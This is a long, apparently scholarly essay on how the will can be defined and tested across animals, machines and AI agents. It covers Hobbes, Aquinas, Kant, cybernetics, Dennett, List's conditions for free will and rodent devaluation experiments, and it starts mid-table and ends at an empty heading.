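|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog hesitates, then swims | No will, only imperfect voluntariness | Wills to cross | No will | An intention if it settled the question, but no resolution |
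| The dog sees the meat and jumps straight in | No will, only imperfect voluntariness | No will, since it did not deliberate | No will | Perhaps an intention |
| The dog turns back halfway | No will, only imperfect voluntariness | Wills to go in, then wills to go back | No will | Gave up an intention, or never had one |
| A woman decides to swim across tomorrow | Has a will and has used it | Has only an inclination so far | Has a will, and uses it if she acts on a principle | An intention, and a resolution if she expects to lose her nerve |
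| An angel sees at once what is best and does it | Has a will | No will, since it did not deliberate | Has a will | Perhaps an intention, but no need for a resolution |

The second row is odd for Hobbes, because it seems wrong that a dog should lose its will by being sure what to do. Elsewhere he says that a single appetite is also the last one, so an action that follows from it is voluntary. This removes the oddity and also covers James's sleeper, who gets up without struggling or deciding. But the definition then no longer requires deliberation, and an agent wills whenever an appetite leads it to act. A wasp that flies straight to the jam would have as much of a will as a person who has spent a week considering whether to change jobs.

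Philosophers disagree about how inner conflict bears on the will, and the example of the angel makes this clearer than the example of the dog. Aquinas and Kant think that a will works best when nothing pulls against it. Kant's holy will needs no commands, and Aquinas thinks that angels are freer than people, although they never have to deliberate. For Holton, resolutions exist because people have inclinations that pull against what they intend. Hobbes goes further in *Leviathan*, where he claims that without alternating appetites there is no deliberation and so no will. Philosophers who take human struggles as their main case will therefore tend to find the dog's hesitation significant, while for Aquinas and Kant it hardly matters how long the dog hesitates.

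Some of this is a disagreement about words. Hobbes says that the dog deliberates and Aquinas says that it doesn't, but by deliberating Hobbes means having appetites that alternate, and Aquinas means considering whether something is a good way to reach an end. Both statements could be true. If researchers found that dogs can compare two ways of reaching food and see each as a way of reaching it, Aquinas would have to revise what he says about dogs, though he could keep his definition. No finding about dogs would settle whether Hobbes or Kant has the better definition of the will, because that depends on what we want the word for. We have a reason to prefer Hobbes's definition if we want to know which creatures act on motives of their own, and Kant's if we want to know which ones can follow a moral rule. A definition can also combine several features, as Christian List does with his three conditions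 for free will.

### Whether human experience comes back in

None of the four definitions mentions the feeling of willing. But we may understand some of their words, such as "appetite", "reason" and "representation", only because of what we find in ourselves.

"Appetite" is the word that most obviously seems to refer to a feeling, because people know what it is like to be hungry. Hobbes tries to avoid this problem by defining an appetite as a motion in the body. He says pleasure is how that motion appears to the one who has it. He thinks some pleasure accompanies every appetite, but he doesn't make pleasure part of what an appetite is. He defines hope as appetite together with the opinion that one will get the thing, so that definition doesn't depend on a feeling either. Hobbes also thinks faces, movements and actions are better signs of what someone wants than words are, since people can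 say what they don't mean. We can therefore learn much of what a dog wants even though it can't speak.

Hobbes may have removed too much. An iron nail moves towards the magnet that causes it to move, and nobody thinks the nail has an appetite. Hobbes can exclude it because, in his view, voluntary movement begins in imagination, with some thought of where to go and how. He then explains imagination as motion left in the body after it has stopped sensing something. Whether this excludes the nail depends on which leftover motions count as imagination, and readers may decide that by asking which ones resemble their own thoughts. In another work, he says that the only proof he can offer of his definitions of deliberation and will is each person's own experience, found by reflecting on his own mind. So, much as with Locke, introspection supports Hobbes's definition without being part of it.

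Aquinas uses "appetite" so broadly that both stones and God have appetites. The Latin word for a stone, *lapis*, supposedly comes from its hurting the foot, though he points out that there is more to a stone than that. In the same way, appetite is named for seeking what one lacks, but it also includes enjoying what one has. This resembles Kripke's idea of fixing the reference of a word. Aquinas also denies that angels have passions such as fear. He thinks the "fury" of demons is a metaphor, used because demons have effects like those of angry people. Under his definition, then, beings that feel no hunger, fear or anger can have a will.

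"Reason" is harder to define without relying on the human case. Kant insists that principles of morality must not depend on "the particular nature of human reason", and he wants to derive them from the concept of a rational being in general. But human beings are the only clear examples of rational beings that anyone has been able to study, so it is hard to tell which features belong to reason as such and which belong to people. This is a real worry, but it doesn't show that the concept is about human beings, just as learning to count on our fingers doesn't make arithmetic about fingers. However, mathematicians can check their results by proof, and there is no equally good way to check whether Kant's list of what a rational being must do is complete, or whether it includes something that only people need.

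"Representation" could mean two things. It might mean consciously having a rule in mind. Then experience is part of Kant's definition after all, and we could not apply it to a creature without knowing whether the creature was conscious. Or it might mean that something in the creature stands for the rule and guides what it does, whether or not the creature is aware of it. The definition would then be functional, and investigators could apply it without settling anything about experience. The second chapter of the *Groundwork* seems compatible with either reading, but in the third Kant equates having a will with being conscious of oneself as the cause of one's own actions. This is a kind of consciousness, though not a feeling that people could observe by looking inward, since Kant thinks introspection shows them only how they appear to themselves. Anyone who takes this part of his account seriously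 therefore cannot apply it to something whose experience is unknown.

Bratman's terms cause the least trouble, because a being that had never made a decision could understand what it is for a state to end deliberation, guide later planning and resist reconsideration. Holton's evidence is more closely tied to people, since he relies partly on how much effort it takes to stick to a resolution, but effort isn't part of his definition of a resolution. The trouble comes from the word "unreasonably", which he needs to define weakness of will. A dog that turns back because the current is too strong for it has not shown a weak will, while one that turns back at the first splash perhaps has. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what it is reasonable for a dog to do, but Holton worked out his standards for people who make plans and try to quit smoking. If we left reasonableness out and measured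 the will only by how firmly a creature sticks to what it has started, a dog that kept swimming after someone had taken the meat away would have the strongest will.

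## Does a definition by function include thermostats, missiles and AI systems?

A lift controller may satisfy a simple functional definition of the will, and under one of Hobbes's wordings a wasp has as much of a will as a person who has deliberated for a week. Critics argue from such cases that functional definitions are too broad. Scientists and philosophers had much the same argument about the word "purpose" in the mid-twentieth century.

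### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It had to calculate from tracking data where a plane would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then wrote a short paper that treats purpose the same way in machines and animals.

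Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, and ignored what is inside the object. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They admitted that this was vague. To make the definition more precise, they concentrated on negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object's behaviour by reducing the remaining error. A toilet cistern, an early example of feedback control in *The Things We Do*, works this way. The rising water lifts a float that closes the valve, so the water stops at the same level whatever the pressure in the pipes.

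By this standard, a torpedo that steers by signals from its target is purposeful. A clock isn't, because it runs in an orderly way without moving toward any final condition. A gun isn't either, because aiming at something is not part of how the gun itself works, even though people use guns for purposes. So a machine does not count as purposeful merely because somebody made it for a purpose.

Rosenblueth and colleagues were less clear about whether purpose always requires feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but they also classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, though the snake strikes too fast to correct its course.

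Their approach was most persuasive when they applied it to a human illness. If a light-seeking machine overcorrects, each swing is wider than the last, and it misses the light. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, try to drink, the hand holding the glass swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. If one explanation fits both the machine and the hand, that is a good reason to describe them in the same terms. But the patient also decided to drink, and nothing in the machine corresponds to that decision.

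The three scientists did not claim that a torpedo has a will. They said that the concept of purpose is based on people's awareness of their own voluntary activity. When someone decides to drink, she selects the purpose of getting the glass to her mouth and doesn't choose the individual muscle movements. As with Locke, introspection helps explain the concept without being part of the definition. They describe people as selecting their purposes, though, and the torpedo doesn't select its target in that way.

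### Taylor's objections and the reply

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), thought that the paper's definitions included far too much. He pointed out that a perfectly still object would be behaving whenever the things around it moved. A lamp post, for example, would be behaving whenever a car passed it.

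He also took "correlation" in its ordinary sense, as any mutual relation between two things, which makes goals very easy to find. A clock that runs down just as the postman knocks has reached a definite correlation in time with the knock, though nobody thinks the clock was aiming at it. Requiring feedback helps here, since no signal from the postman guided the clock. It helps less with another of Taylor's worries, that people identify a machine's goal by tacitly bringing in human purposes. Suppose a torpedo steers towards the noise of a ship's engine. Its goal might be to hit the ship or only to line up with the noise. The steering mechanism is the same either way, and people probably say "hit the ship" because that is what the navy wants.

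In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. In a passage that *The Things We Do* quotes, they imagined a car pursuing a man along a road and saw no important difference, for the analysis of purpose, between a human driver and mechanical controls.

Whether a driver or a simple steering mechanism controls the car makes little difference to the man it is chasing. But a driver might brake because she recognises him as her brother, or give up for fear of the police and come back the next day. A simple steering mechanism would do neither. Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer that braking and coming back are only more behaviour, and that someone could build a machine that did both. That seems right, but it means we have to consider what the driver or the machine would do in many different circumstances,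 not just in a single chase.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account of agency covers this wider range of behaviour. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting what it will do by working out what it should believe and want in its situation, then assuming it will act sensibly. The alternative is often the physical stance, predicting from physical laws and the thing's physical state. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system, as Christian List (2025) reports in *Can AI systems have free will?*.

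Chadderdon, in *Assessing Machine Volition*, retells an example Dennett used to show that such patterns are real. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Someone could set up a very large grid so that its patterns carried out a chess program. A person watching individual cells would see nothing that looked like trying to win, but one who treated the whole grid as a chess player could often predict its next move. In Dennett's view, the goal of winning is real in roughly the way a centre of gravity is, though neither is an extra physical part.

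The word "voluminously" matters here because attributing beliefs and desires to something may predict little or nothing new. Saying that a falling stone wants to be lower predicts nothing beyond what gravity already predicts. The thermostat is a harder case. Saying that it "believes" the room is too cold and "desires" a higher temperature correctly predicts when the heating will come on, but very little else.

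### List's three conditions

List develops Dennett's approach into an account of free will. On his account, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

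He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Neither definition refers to feelings.

List argues that explaining an action by the agent's beliefs and desires assumes that the agent had alternatives. For example, a political scientist who explains why someone voted for a party assumes that the voter could choose between parties, evaluated them in some way, and picked one as a result.

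This seems to conflict with determinism, since the exact state of a computer or a brain may allow only one next action. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of someone's beliefs and goals fits many exact brain states, which may lead to different actions. Relative to that description, more than one action is possible, even if the exact state allows only one. One might object that a tossed coin is also "open" in this sense, because the description "tossed coin" fits throws that land either way. List can accept this, since the coin has no beliefs or goals and so fails the condition of intentional agency.

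He doesn't think free choices have to be unpredictable. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and friends who know this can predict his order, but the choice is still up to him.

For causal control, List uses two counterfactual tests. A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if both of these are true:

1. If the person did not have the mental state, she would not perform the action.
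2. If she had the mental state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Her intention to vote yes passes both tests, because she would have kept her arm down without it and, given that intention, would still have raised her arm if the room had been slightly warmer or the chairperson had coughed.

She would probably still have voted yes if her neurons had not been in the exact state they were in. If one neuron had fired a moment later, for example, she would still have intended to vote yes and would still have raised her arm. List concludes that the intention explains the vote better than the exact brain state does, even though the brain carries out the intention.

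List treats the success of these explanations as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett, in some of his writings, defines agency by it. List compares this success to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much. Similarly, if we can explain a system well only by attributing beliefs and goals to it, that is evidence that it really has them.

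List also holds that free will does not require conscious experience. He leaves consciousness out because he wants a definition with as few built-in assumptions as possible. Philosophers sometimes imagine a "zombie" that works exactly like a person but feels nothing. If such a being is possible, it could meet all three conditions. A being that passively underwent experiences and controlled nothing would not meet them. List accepts that most agents with free will may be conscious. Some philosophers think that beliefs or goals require consciousness, and they would reject his conclusion.

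Intentional agency and causal control together come close to the rough sense of "will", and adding alternative possibilities would make a will free. But List thinks that intentional explanation always assumes alternatives, which leaves little room for a will that is not free. His conditions also don't require an agent to keep to its choice, which was central for Bratman and Holton, so something that changed its mind every second could have free will in List's sense and never get anything done.

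### A thermostat, a chess program and a language-model agent

List thinks calling a thermostat an agent would over-interpret it, because a mechanical explanation works just as well and is arguably simpler. So it fails the condition of intentional agency. It also seems to lack alternatives, because even if we describe only the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting, there is just one thing a working thermostat will do.

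Causal control is less straightforward. If the sensor had not registered cold, the heating would have stayed off, and when the sensor registers cold in similar circumstances, the heating comes on. Both counterfactuals are true, so the thermostat lacks control in List's sense only because the sensor's state is not a belief. Whether it has control therefore depends almost entirely on whether we have reason to call it an agent. The same is probably true of a heat-seeking missile, since an engineer can explain its steering by the signal from its sensor and the movement of its fins.

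A chess program goes through the legal moves, scores each one, and plays the move with the best score. Although this looks like choosing, List doesn't attribute free will to the program, because we can also describe it without mentioning choice, as a system with a rule that takes it from each position to exactly one next position.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (2000), by contrast, thought that a car has no free will but a chess program has a little, because the program considers alternatives. He also gave a precise sense in which a deterministic machine "can" do what it never does. In his account, a component of the machine can bring about a result if some sequence of signals, sent in place of the component's own output, would bring it about.

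In one of his examples, slightly simplified, a counter starts at 0 and never goes down. The first component can put the counter at 1 by sending a signal that adds 1 at the first step, but its rule makes it add 2 instead. A second component can add either 0 or 2 at the same step. It cannot put the counter at 1, because the first component's signal takes the counter past 1.

This sense of "can" also fits a thermostat, which can leave the heating off in a cold room but won't. For McCarthy, the chess program differs because it goes through its options, though he notes that it scores them one by one, whereas a person would compare their consequences in detail.

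List's case against the chess program is weaker than his case against the thermostat. In practice nobody could write out the best move for every possible chess position, so to state the rule we would probably have to say that the program plays the move with the highest score. List concedes in a note that someone might then argue that we are still using the language of choice. The program's scores also pass his two counterfactual tests, at least roughly. If it had scored the rook move lower, it would have played something else, and it would usually play the rook move again in similar positions if it scored the move the same. It is therefore disputable whether the program meets the condition of intentional agency, and the other two conditions depend on the answer.

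A language model produces text by predicting what comes next. A language-model agent is a system in which the model also uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Some critics doubt that these systems have beliefs, because a model may give inconsistent answers when people reword a question. It may be a "stochastic parrot", a phrase List quotes from Bender and colleagues, that produces likely text without representing anything.

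List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs if an accurate picture of the world helped it to predict. Whether such a system has done so is largely an empirical question. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of places and dates inside language models that stayed stable when the prompt changed. This is some evidence of belief-like states but not of goals, and an agent would also need states that represent what it is trying to bring about.

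If a language-model agent does have such states, List would say that it also has alternatives, even if its circuits determine what it does. Researchers could then test for causal control by changing the represented goal and seeing whether the agent acted differently. They could also reword the instructions without changing the goal. If trivial rewording often changed what the agent did, the goal would not meet the requirement that it lead to the same action in similar circumstances. An agent might pass these tests on simple tasks but fail them on longer ones.

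Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. List doesn't think this rules out free will, because an agent can be dormant some of the time, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Such a drone would take more initiative than a chatbot.

### Martela's claim about current systems

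Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher, went further in 2025 and argued that language-model agents already have what he calls functional free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he considered Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of present-day drones. He concluded that both seem to have goals, make genuine choices and control what they do, and that we need to assume the latest agents have free will to understand and predict them.

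The drone is a thought experiment, so it can show how the three conditions apply but not that any existing machine meets them. Voyager is a better test because it is a real system. But supporting Martela's claim would require showing that explanations in terms of goals work better than explanations that leave them out, not just that they sound natural.

List regards Martela's approach as broadly consistent with his own, but he aims to say what free will in AI would require, not to establish that current systems have it. He also rejects Martela's distinction between "physical" and "functional" free will because it may suggest that the functional kind is a lesser version. List holds that free will exists only at the level where we describe agents as having beliefs and making choices, so there is no physical kind to contrast with the functional one.

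### Observers, designers and consciousness

An observer takes a stance, so one might object that the stance's usefulness is a fact about the observer and not about the machine. McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could predict a chess program by following its electronics, while a human chess player might be able to say only that the program will avoid certain disastrous moves. The Martians would not need to mention the program's goals, and presumably they could predict people in the same way. But it would be odd to say that whether people have wills depends on whether such Martians are observing them.

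List can answer that his two counterfactuals are true or false regardless of who is watching. The committee member would still have raised her arm if she had had the same intention but a slightly different brain state. A Martian who knew only her exact brain state could predict the vote, but would miss that many other brain states with the same intention would also have led to it.

This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. List also suggests that attributing free will to an AI system may be warranted when the system is so complex that explaining it without goals is practically infeasible, and what is feasible depends on the observer. A program might be hard to explain mechanically only because its programmers wrote it badly, which would be poor evidence that it has a will. Better evidence would be that changing one goal-like state changed the program's behaviour in many situations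 in the way we would expect from that change.

Another objection is that a machine's goals come from its designers. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this against List, drawing on Robert Kane's view that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own ends. The paper argues that a goal a developer coded did not originate with the machine, however cleverly the machine pursues it.

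List thinks nobody could fully meet this requirement, because people do not control everything that shaped their characters. The person getting out of bed in James's example did not choose to dislike the cold. List also compares AI systems with companies. Kendy Hess argues that companies act from their own motives and respond to reasons, rather than being puppets of outside forces. A company can decide to close a factory even though its founders set the company's purpose.

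The Tehran philosophers say that this sidesteps the issue, because where a goal came from matters morally. It may well matter when we ask whom to blame, but it matters less to whether the machine settles on an action and carries it out. They also draw a more useful distinction between agents that can revise their ultimate goals in light of what they value and agents that can't. A delivery robot might change its route a hundred times without being able to give up delivering parcels, whereas a courier can decide that she no longer wants to be a courier. If a will requires this ability, then many machines lack one even if they are skilled at choosing how to reach their goals.

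They also argue that autonomy without consciousness is not free will, and distinguish three levels:

- **Functional autonomy** is the flexible pursuit of fixed goals without human intervention from moment to moment.
- **Strong free will** adds the ability to revise ultimate goals. They think this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt, pride and regret.
- **Moral responsibility** further adds sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons.

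They place all current AI systems at the level of functional autonomy, and claim that List mistakes this for free will.

Their argument also depends on the premise that nothing can revise its goals on the basis of values unless it can feel that something matters. This is plausible for people, who often change their lives because they are unhappy or ashamed. But we can describe goal revision by what it does: an agent compares a goal with its other standards and drops the goal if they conflict. Saying that this would not be real revision without feeling assumes much of what the argument is meant to establish. They also appeal to studies of when ordinary people attribute free will, which are evidence about how people use the term.

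*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* also criticises List for treating descriptions in terms of beliefs and choices as convenient summaries with no causal role. This criticism does not fit List's account, which includes causal control among its three conditions and argues that mental states can be the causes that make the difference.

The Tehran philosophers have a stronger point when they worry that developers will escape blame by saying that the system, not they, made the decision. List holds that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so on his view the excuse does not work. More than one party can also be responsible. If a dog bites a visitor, we can say that the dog did it of its own accord and still make the owner pay.

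### Drawing the line more finely

Part of the difficulty may come from expecting a yes or no answer. Chadderdon defines volition as the capacity for adaptive decision-making, where "adaptive" means suited to a goal, and ranks systems by how much of it they have. He had considered calling anything volitional that behaves differently in similar surroundings, but this would put thermostats and computer-controlled video game characters in the same class as people.

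His scale has four main levels, each with sublevels. An investigator starts at the bottom and asks one question for each sublevel until the answer is no. The levels are ordered, but the scale has no unit, so it would make no sense to say that a dog has twice as much volition as a wasp.

| Level | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | None | Rocks, spoons |
| 0.1 | Does it act without obvious outside prompting? | Clocks, wind-up dolls |
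| 0.2 | Do conditions around it change what it does? | Running engines |
| 1.0 | Does it seem to approach or avoid something? | Thermostats, heat-seeking missiles |
| 1.1 | Do its goals change with its condition or surroundings? | Insects, the ghosts in Pac-Man |
| 2.0 | Does it learn new ways to approach or avoid things? | Simple animals that learn preferences |
| 2.1 | Can it do tasks that need working memory? | Animals that keep an item in mind during a task |
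| 2.2 | Can it do tasks that need long-term memory? | Scrub-jays that return to hidden food |
| 2.3 | Can it evaluate several possibilities without acting? | Animals that navigate complex spaces |
| 3.0 | Does it send and respond to social cues? | Rats, dogs, horses |
| 3.1 | Can it pick up and move objects? | Monkeys, apes |
| 3.2 | Does it use language with syntax? | Humans before writing |
| 3.3 | Does it store symbols outside itself? | Modern humans |

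Volition begins at Level 1.0, so the definition still includes the thermostat. This seems less strange when the thermostat is at the bottom of a long scale, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a thermostat has no will at all.

The order of the questions causes more trouble. Chadderdon notes that a chess program evaluates possibilities as a Level 2.3 system does, but could be placed at Level 0.0 with rocks because it often sits idle until someone presses a key. A language-model agent has the same problem. It can use language and store text, the abilities at the top of the scale, but it may fail the question for Level 0.1 if it waits for a prompt. If we test it in the middle of a long task, it may get as far as the question about learning at Level 2.0, where the answer could depend on whether keeping notes for later counts as learning. Chadderdon accepts that volition has several dimensions,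 and reporting a system's answers to all the questions would probably be more informative than stopping at the first no.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose a different criterion in *Discovering Agents*. They suggest that an agent is something that would change its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. This separates things that act because of the effects their actions have from things whose actions merely happen to have those effects.

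Suppose an electrician miswires a house so that the thermostat's "on" signal starts the air conditioning. The thermostat keeps sending the signal as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. Its designer would have wired it differently if she had known, so the designer and thermostat together might pass. A chess program would change its play if someone gave it new rules for how rooks move, but not if the rules changed and nobody updated the program. Suppose also that a command a language-model agent uses to save files now deletes them. If the agent read the results and switched to another command, that would be evidence of agency in this sense, and investigators could collect it without knowing whether the agent felt anything.

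We can also apply the criterion to the car that pursues a man by imagining that someone has secretly reversed its steering, so that turning the wheel left sends the car right. A human driver would swerve, realise something was wrong, and try steering the other way. Simple mechanical controls would turn the car further off course with every correction. But engineers can build controls that detect the reversal and adjust to it, and these would pass the test even if they did nothing else we associate with a will. To exclude them, we would have to require more than adaptation, such as the ability to choose among several goals or to give up the chase.

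## How can will be tested for in animals that cannot describe it?

Psychologists test animals by changing what an action leads to, or how much the animal wants the result, and watching whether the animal acts differently. Hobbes thought animals have wills because they waver between appetites, but wavering has many possible causes, and experiments can rule some of them out.

### Spoiling the food

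A hungry rat presses a lever and gets food. It may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it. Or the food may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the pressing movement, so that the rat presses without any thought of food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell these apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then put one group off the earned food and another group off the free food by making the rats ill after eating it, a step called outcome devaluation. Then they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food. In both experiments, the rats put off the earned food pressed less than those put off the free food.

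No food came during the test, so a rat could not learn to press less by pressing and tasting the spoiled food. To press less, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty. A rat that has learned only a link between the lever and the movement should press as much as before, because pressing itself never made it ill. Psychologists therefore take reduced pressing as a sign of goal-directed action and unchanged pressing as a sign of habit.

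The group that developed an aversion to the free food is a control, since illness might make any rat sluggish or wary. Both groups had been ill, and Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

According to *GOALIATH*, a paper on theories of goals, Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an action is goal-directed if the animal shows that it knows how the action is related to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it in some sense wants the outcome (the desire criterion). These criteria are close to List's condition of intentional agency, and researchers can check them in a rat with the devaluation test.

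The strongest simpler explanation is that a lever often paired with food becomes attractive in itself, and less attractive when the food becomes unpleasant. Psychologists call this Pavlovian attraction. The rat would then press less because it approached the lever less, without knowing that pressing produced anything.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found that this explanation probably holds for some actions. They trained thirsty rats to do two things in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a reward of sugar water. They made eight rats ill straight after the session and another eight six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats made ill straight away did the second action less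 than the others did, but the first just as much. In another experiment, all the rats were made ill straight away, and half tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats did the first action less than the rest did, but the second just as much. The researchers concluded that Pavlovian attraction influences the action closest to the reward, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned to place on the reward by tasting it.

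Another way to separate the explanations is to make the action counterproductive. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press a lever for a sweet drink and then changed the rule. The drink now came by itself every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock, so a mouse that kept pressing got less. Mice with little training readily cut down their pressing. A mouse merely drawn to the lever would have had less reason to stop, although the lever had also become a poorer sign that a drink was coming. The test is similar to the one Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents, as both examine whether behavior changes when actions have different effects.

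Rats are also surprisingly bad at predicting what they will want. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes hungry rats that learned one action for food pellets and another for sugar solution. When researchers made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats did not work harder for the solution until they had drunk some while thirsty. A thirsty person would hardly need to try the drink first. Holton's resolutions require someone to expect a future inclination and prepare for it. If a rat cannot predict how much it will value a drink when thirsty, it probably cannot resolve to resist one.

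### When pressing becomes a habit

After enough practice, animals often go on pressing for food they no longer want. Manusky and colleagues compared 27 mice that had either two or seven days of practice on the final reward schedule. Before each test, a mouse drank as much as it liked of either the flavour it had worked for or another one. The briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally after either flavour. But when the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region important for habits, overtrained mice became sensitive to the drink's value again. So the practice had apparently overridden their goal-directed control without destroying it.

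Whether a rat's lever pressing becomes a habit depends on more than the number of presses. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses when the lever is available for long sessions. In another procedure, where pressing earned food only during a 30-second tone, rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses. Roughly half of those tones ended without any food. When Bouton and his colleagues arranged for every tone to bring food, the rats formed a habit. He suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

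Reward schedules can also affect whether behavior stays goal-directed. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats stayed goal-directed through long training when food depended on how many times they pressed. In the first experiment of *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats became insensitive to devaluation when rewards were frequent but not when they were rarer, though the rats rewarded more often had also eaten more of the food.

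A simpler explanation of unchanged pressing is that the animal still wants the food. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) trained hungry rats and let them eat the pellets when they were no longer hungry, so that they could learn that the pellets were now worth less. This reduced pressing after moderate training but not after long training. The difference came from how often the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, not from how often they had pressed. With more experience of eating the pellets when full, even overtrained rats pressed less, so at least some of them may have kept pressing because they still valued the pellets, not out of habit.

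The same problem affects research on people. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) had 107 students press keys for money over one day or three, then made one of the outcomes lose money. Most students stopped pursuing that outcome, and the extra training made no difference. Habit-like pressing was more common among students who had misunderstood the instructions about which outcome had changed. Some earlier studies had devalued snacks by letting people eat their fill, but a person who is full may still want a snack for later. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) ran three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key began to make the reward less likely, and also found no sign of habit after three days of practice.

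People do have habits outside the laboratory. Someone who means to drive to the shops on Saturday may find herself on the road to work. Bouton classes habits as a kind of voluntary behaviour, and her driving is not a reflex, but the habit interfered with what she had decided to do. A devaluation test can detect this sort of failure in a rat, even when someone watching it press the lever would see nothing wrong.

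A rat that passes the test may never have decided anything. It may just follow whichever desire is strongest at the moment, which would count as will under Hobbes's definition but not Bratman's.

### Flies that turn for no apparent reason

A rat pressing a lever has a reason to do so, but some animals also vary their behaviour when nothing around them changes. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) fixed fruit flies in place and recorded their attempts to turn in flight. The timing of the turns resembled a Lévy flight, which has many short intervals and a few very long ones, in a mixture that looks much the same over seconds as over minutes. If the turns came from random noise in an otherwise mechanical brain, their timing should have had no pattern. The researchers suggested that a general neural mechanism produces spontaneous behaviour.

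Björn Brembs, one of the researchers, built a larger proposal on findings of this kind. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), he rejects the metaphysical idea of free will but also denies that animals are automata that respond predictably to stimuli. He thinks brains, including very small ones, combine reliable responses with flexible decision-making. An unpredictable animal is harder for a predator to catch, and it can find food that one with a fixed routine would miss.

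*Predictable or Not?* quotes an observation by the biologist Seymour Benzer that may seem to support Brembs. When Benzer put flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other, most but not all of them ran to the light. He then separated the runners from the others and tested each group again, and the same percentage ran in both. If 80 out of 100 flies ran the first time, about 64 of those 80 would run the second time, and so would 16 of the 20 that had stayed behind. So the flies that ran the first time were not born runners. Benzer said that each fly makes its own decision.

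Benzer's result shows that knowing what a fly did last time doesn't help to predict what it will do next. This is compatible with the fly choosing, but also with something in the fly working like a coin. A hundred biased coins would give the same result without choosing anything. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, then separating the heads from the tails and tossing again gives about 80% heads in both groups.

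Maye and colleagues' pattern has more structure than a series of coin tosses, but a fly may not need to make a decision to produce it. *Optimal searching behaviour generated intrinsically by the central pattern generator for locomotion* describes how fly larvae crawled when the activity of their brain and sensory neurons was blocked. They still moved in paths like a Lévy walk, in which the probability of a move of length *l* is roughly proportional to *l*<sup>−μ</sup>. Their average μ was 1.96, so a move twice as long was about a quarter as likely. In theory, a μ close to 2 is best for finding scarce food without any information about where it is. The pattern in flying adults could have a different source from the one in crawling larvae. Still, if a larva can produce such a pattern with its brain blocked, the pattern is poor evidence that a fly is deciding. Similarly, *Information Driven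 Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes a fully deterministic robot controller that produces varied behaviour whose exact source an observer could not identify.

An animal chooses only if something about its options, as it represents them, affects what it does. If a fly turns left, but not because of anything about turning left, the turn was unprompted but not chosen. In List's terms, the fly might have alternative possibilities without intentional agency. Predictable behaviour can also be chosen, as when List orders his usual non-alcoholic drink. Brembs does not equate free will with randomness, and he may be right that variation helps an animal that can choose by giving it more options. To show that a fly chooses, researchers would need evidence that it tries different movements and keeps to the ones that work.

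### Waiting for something better

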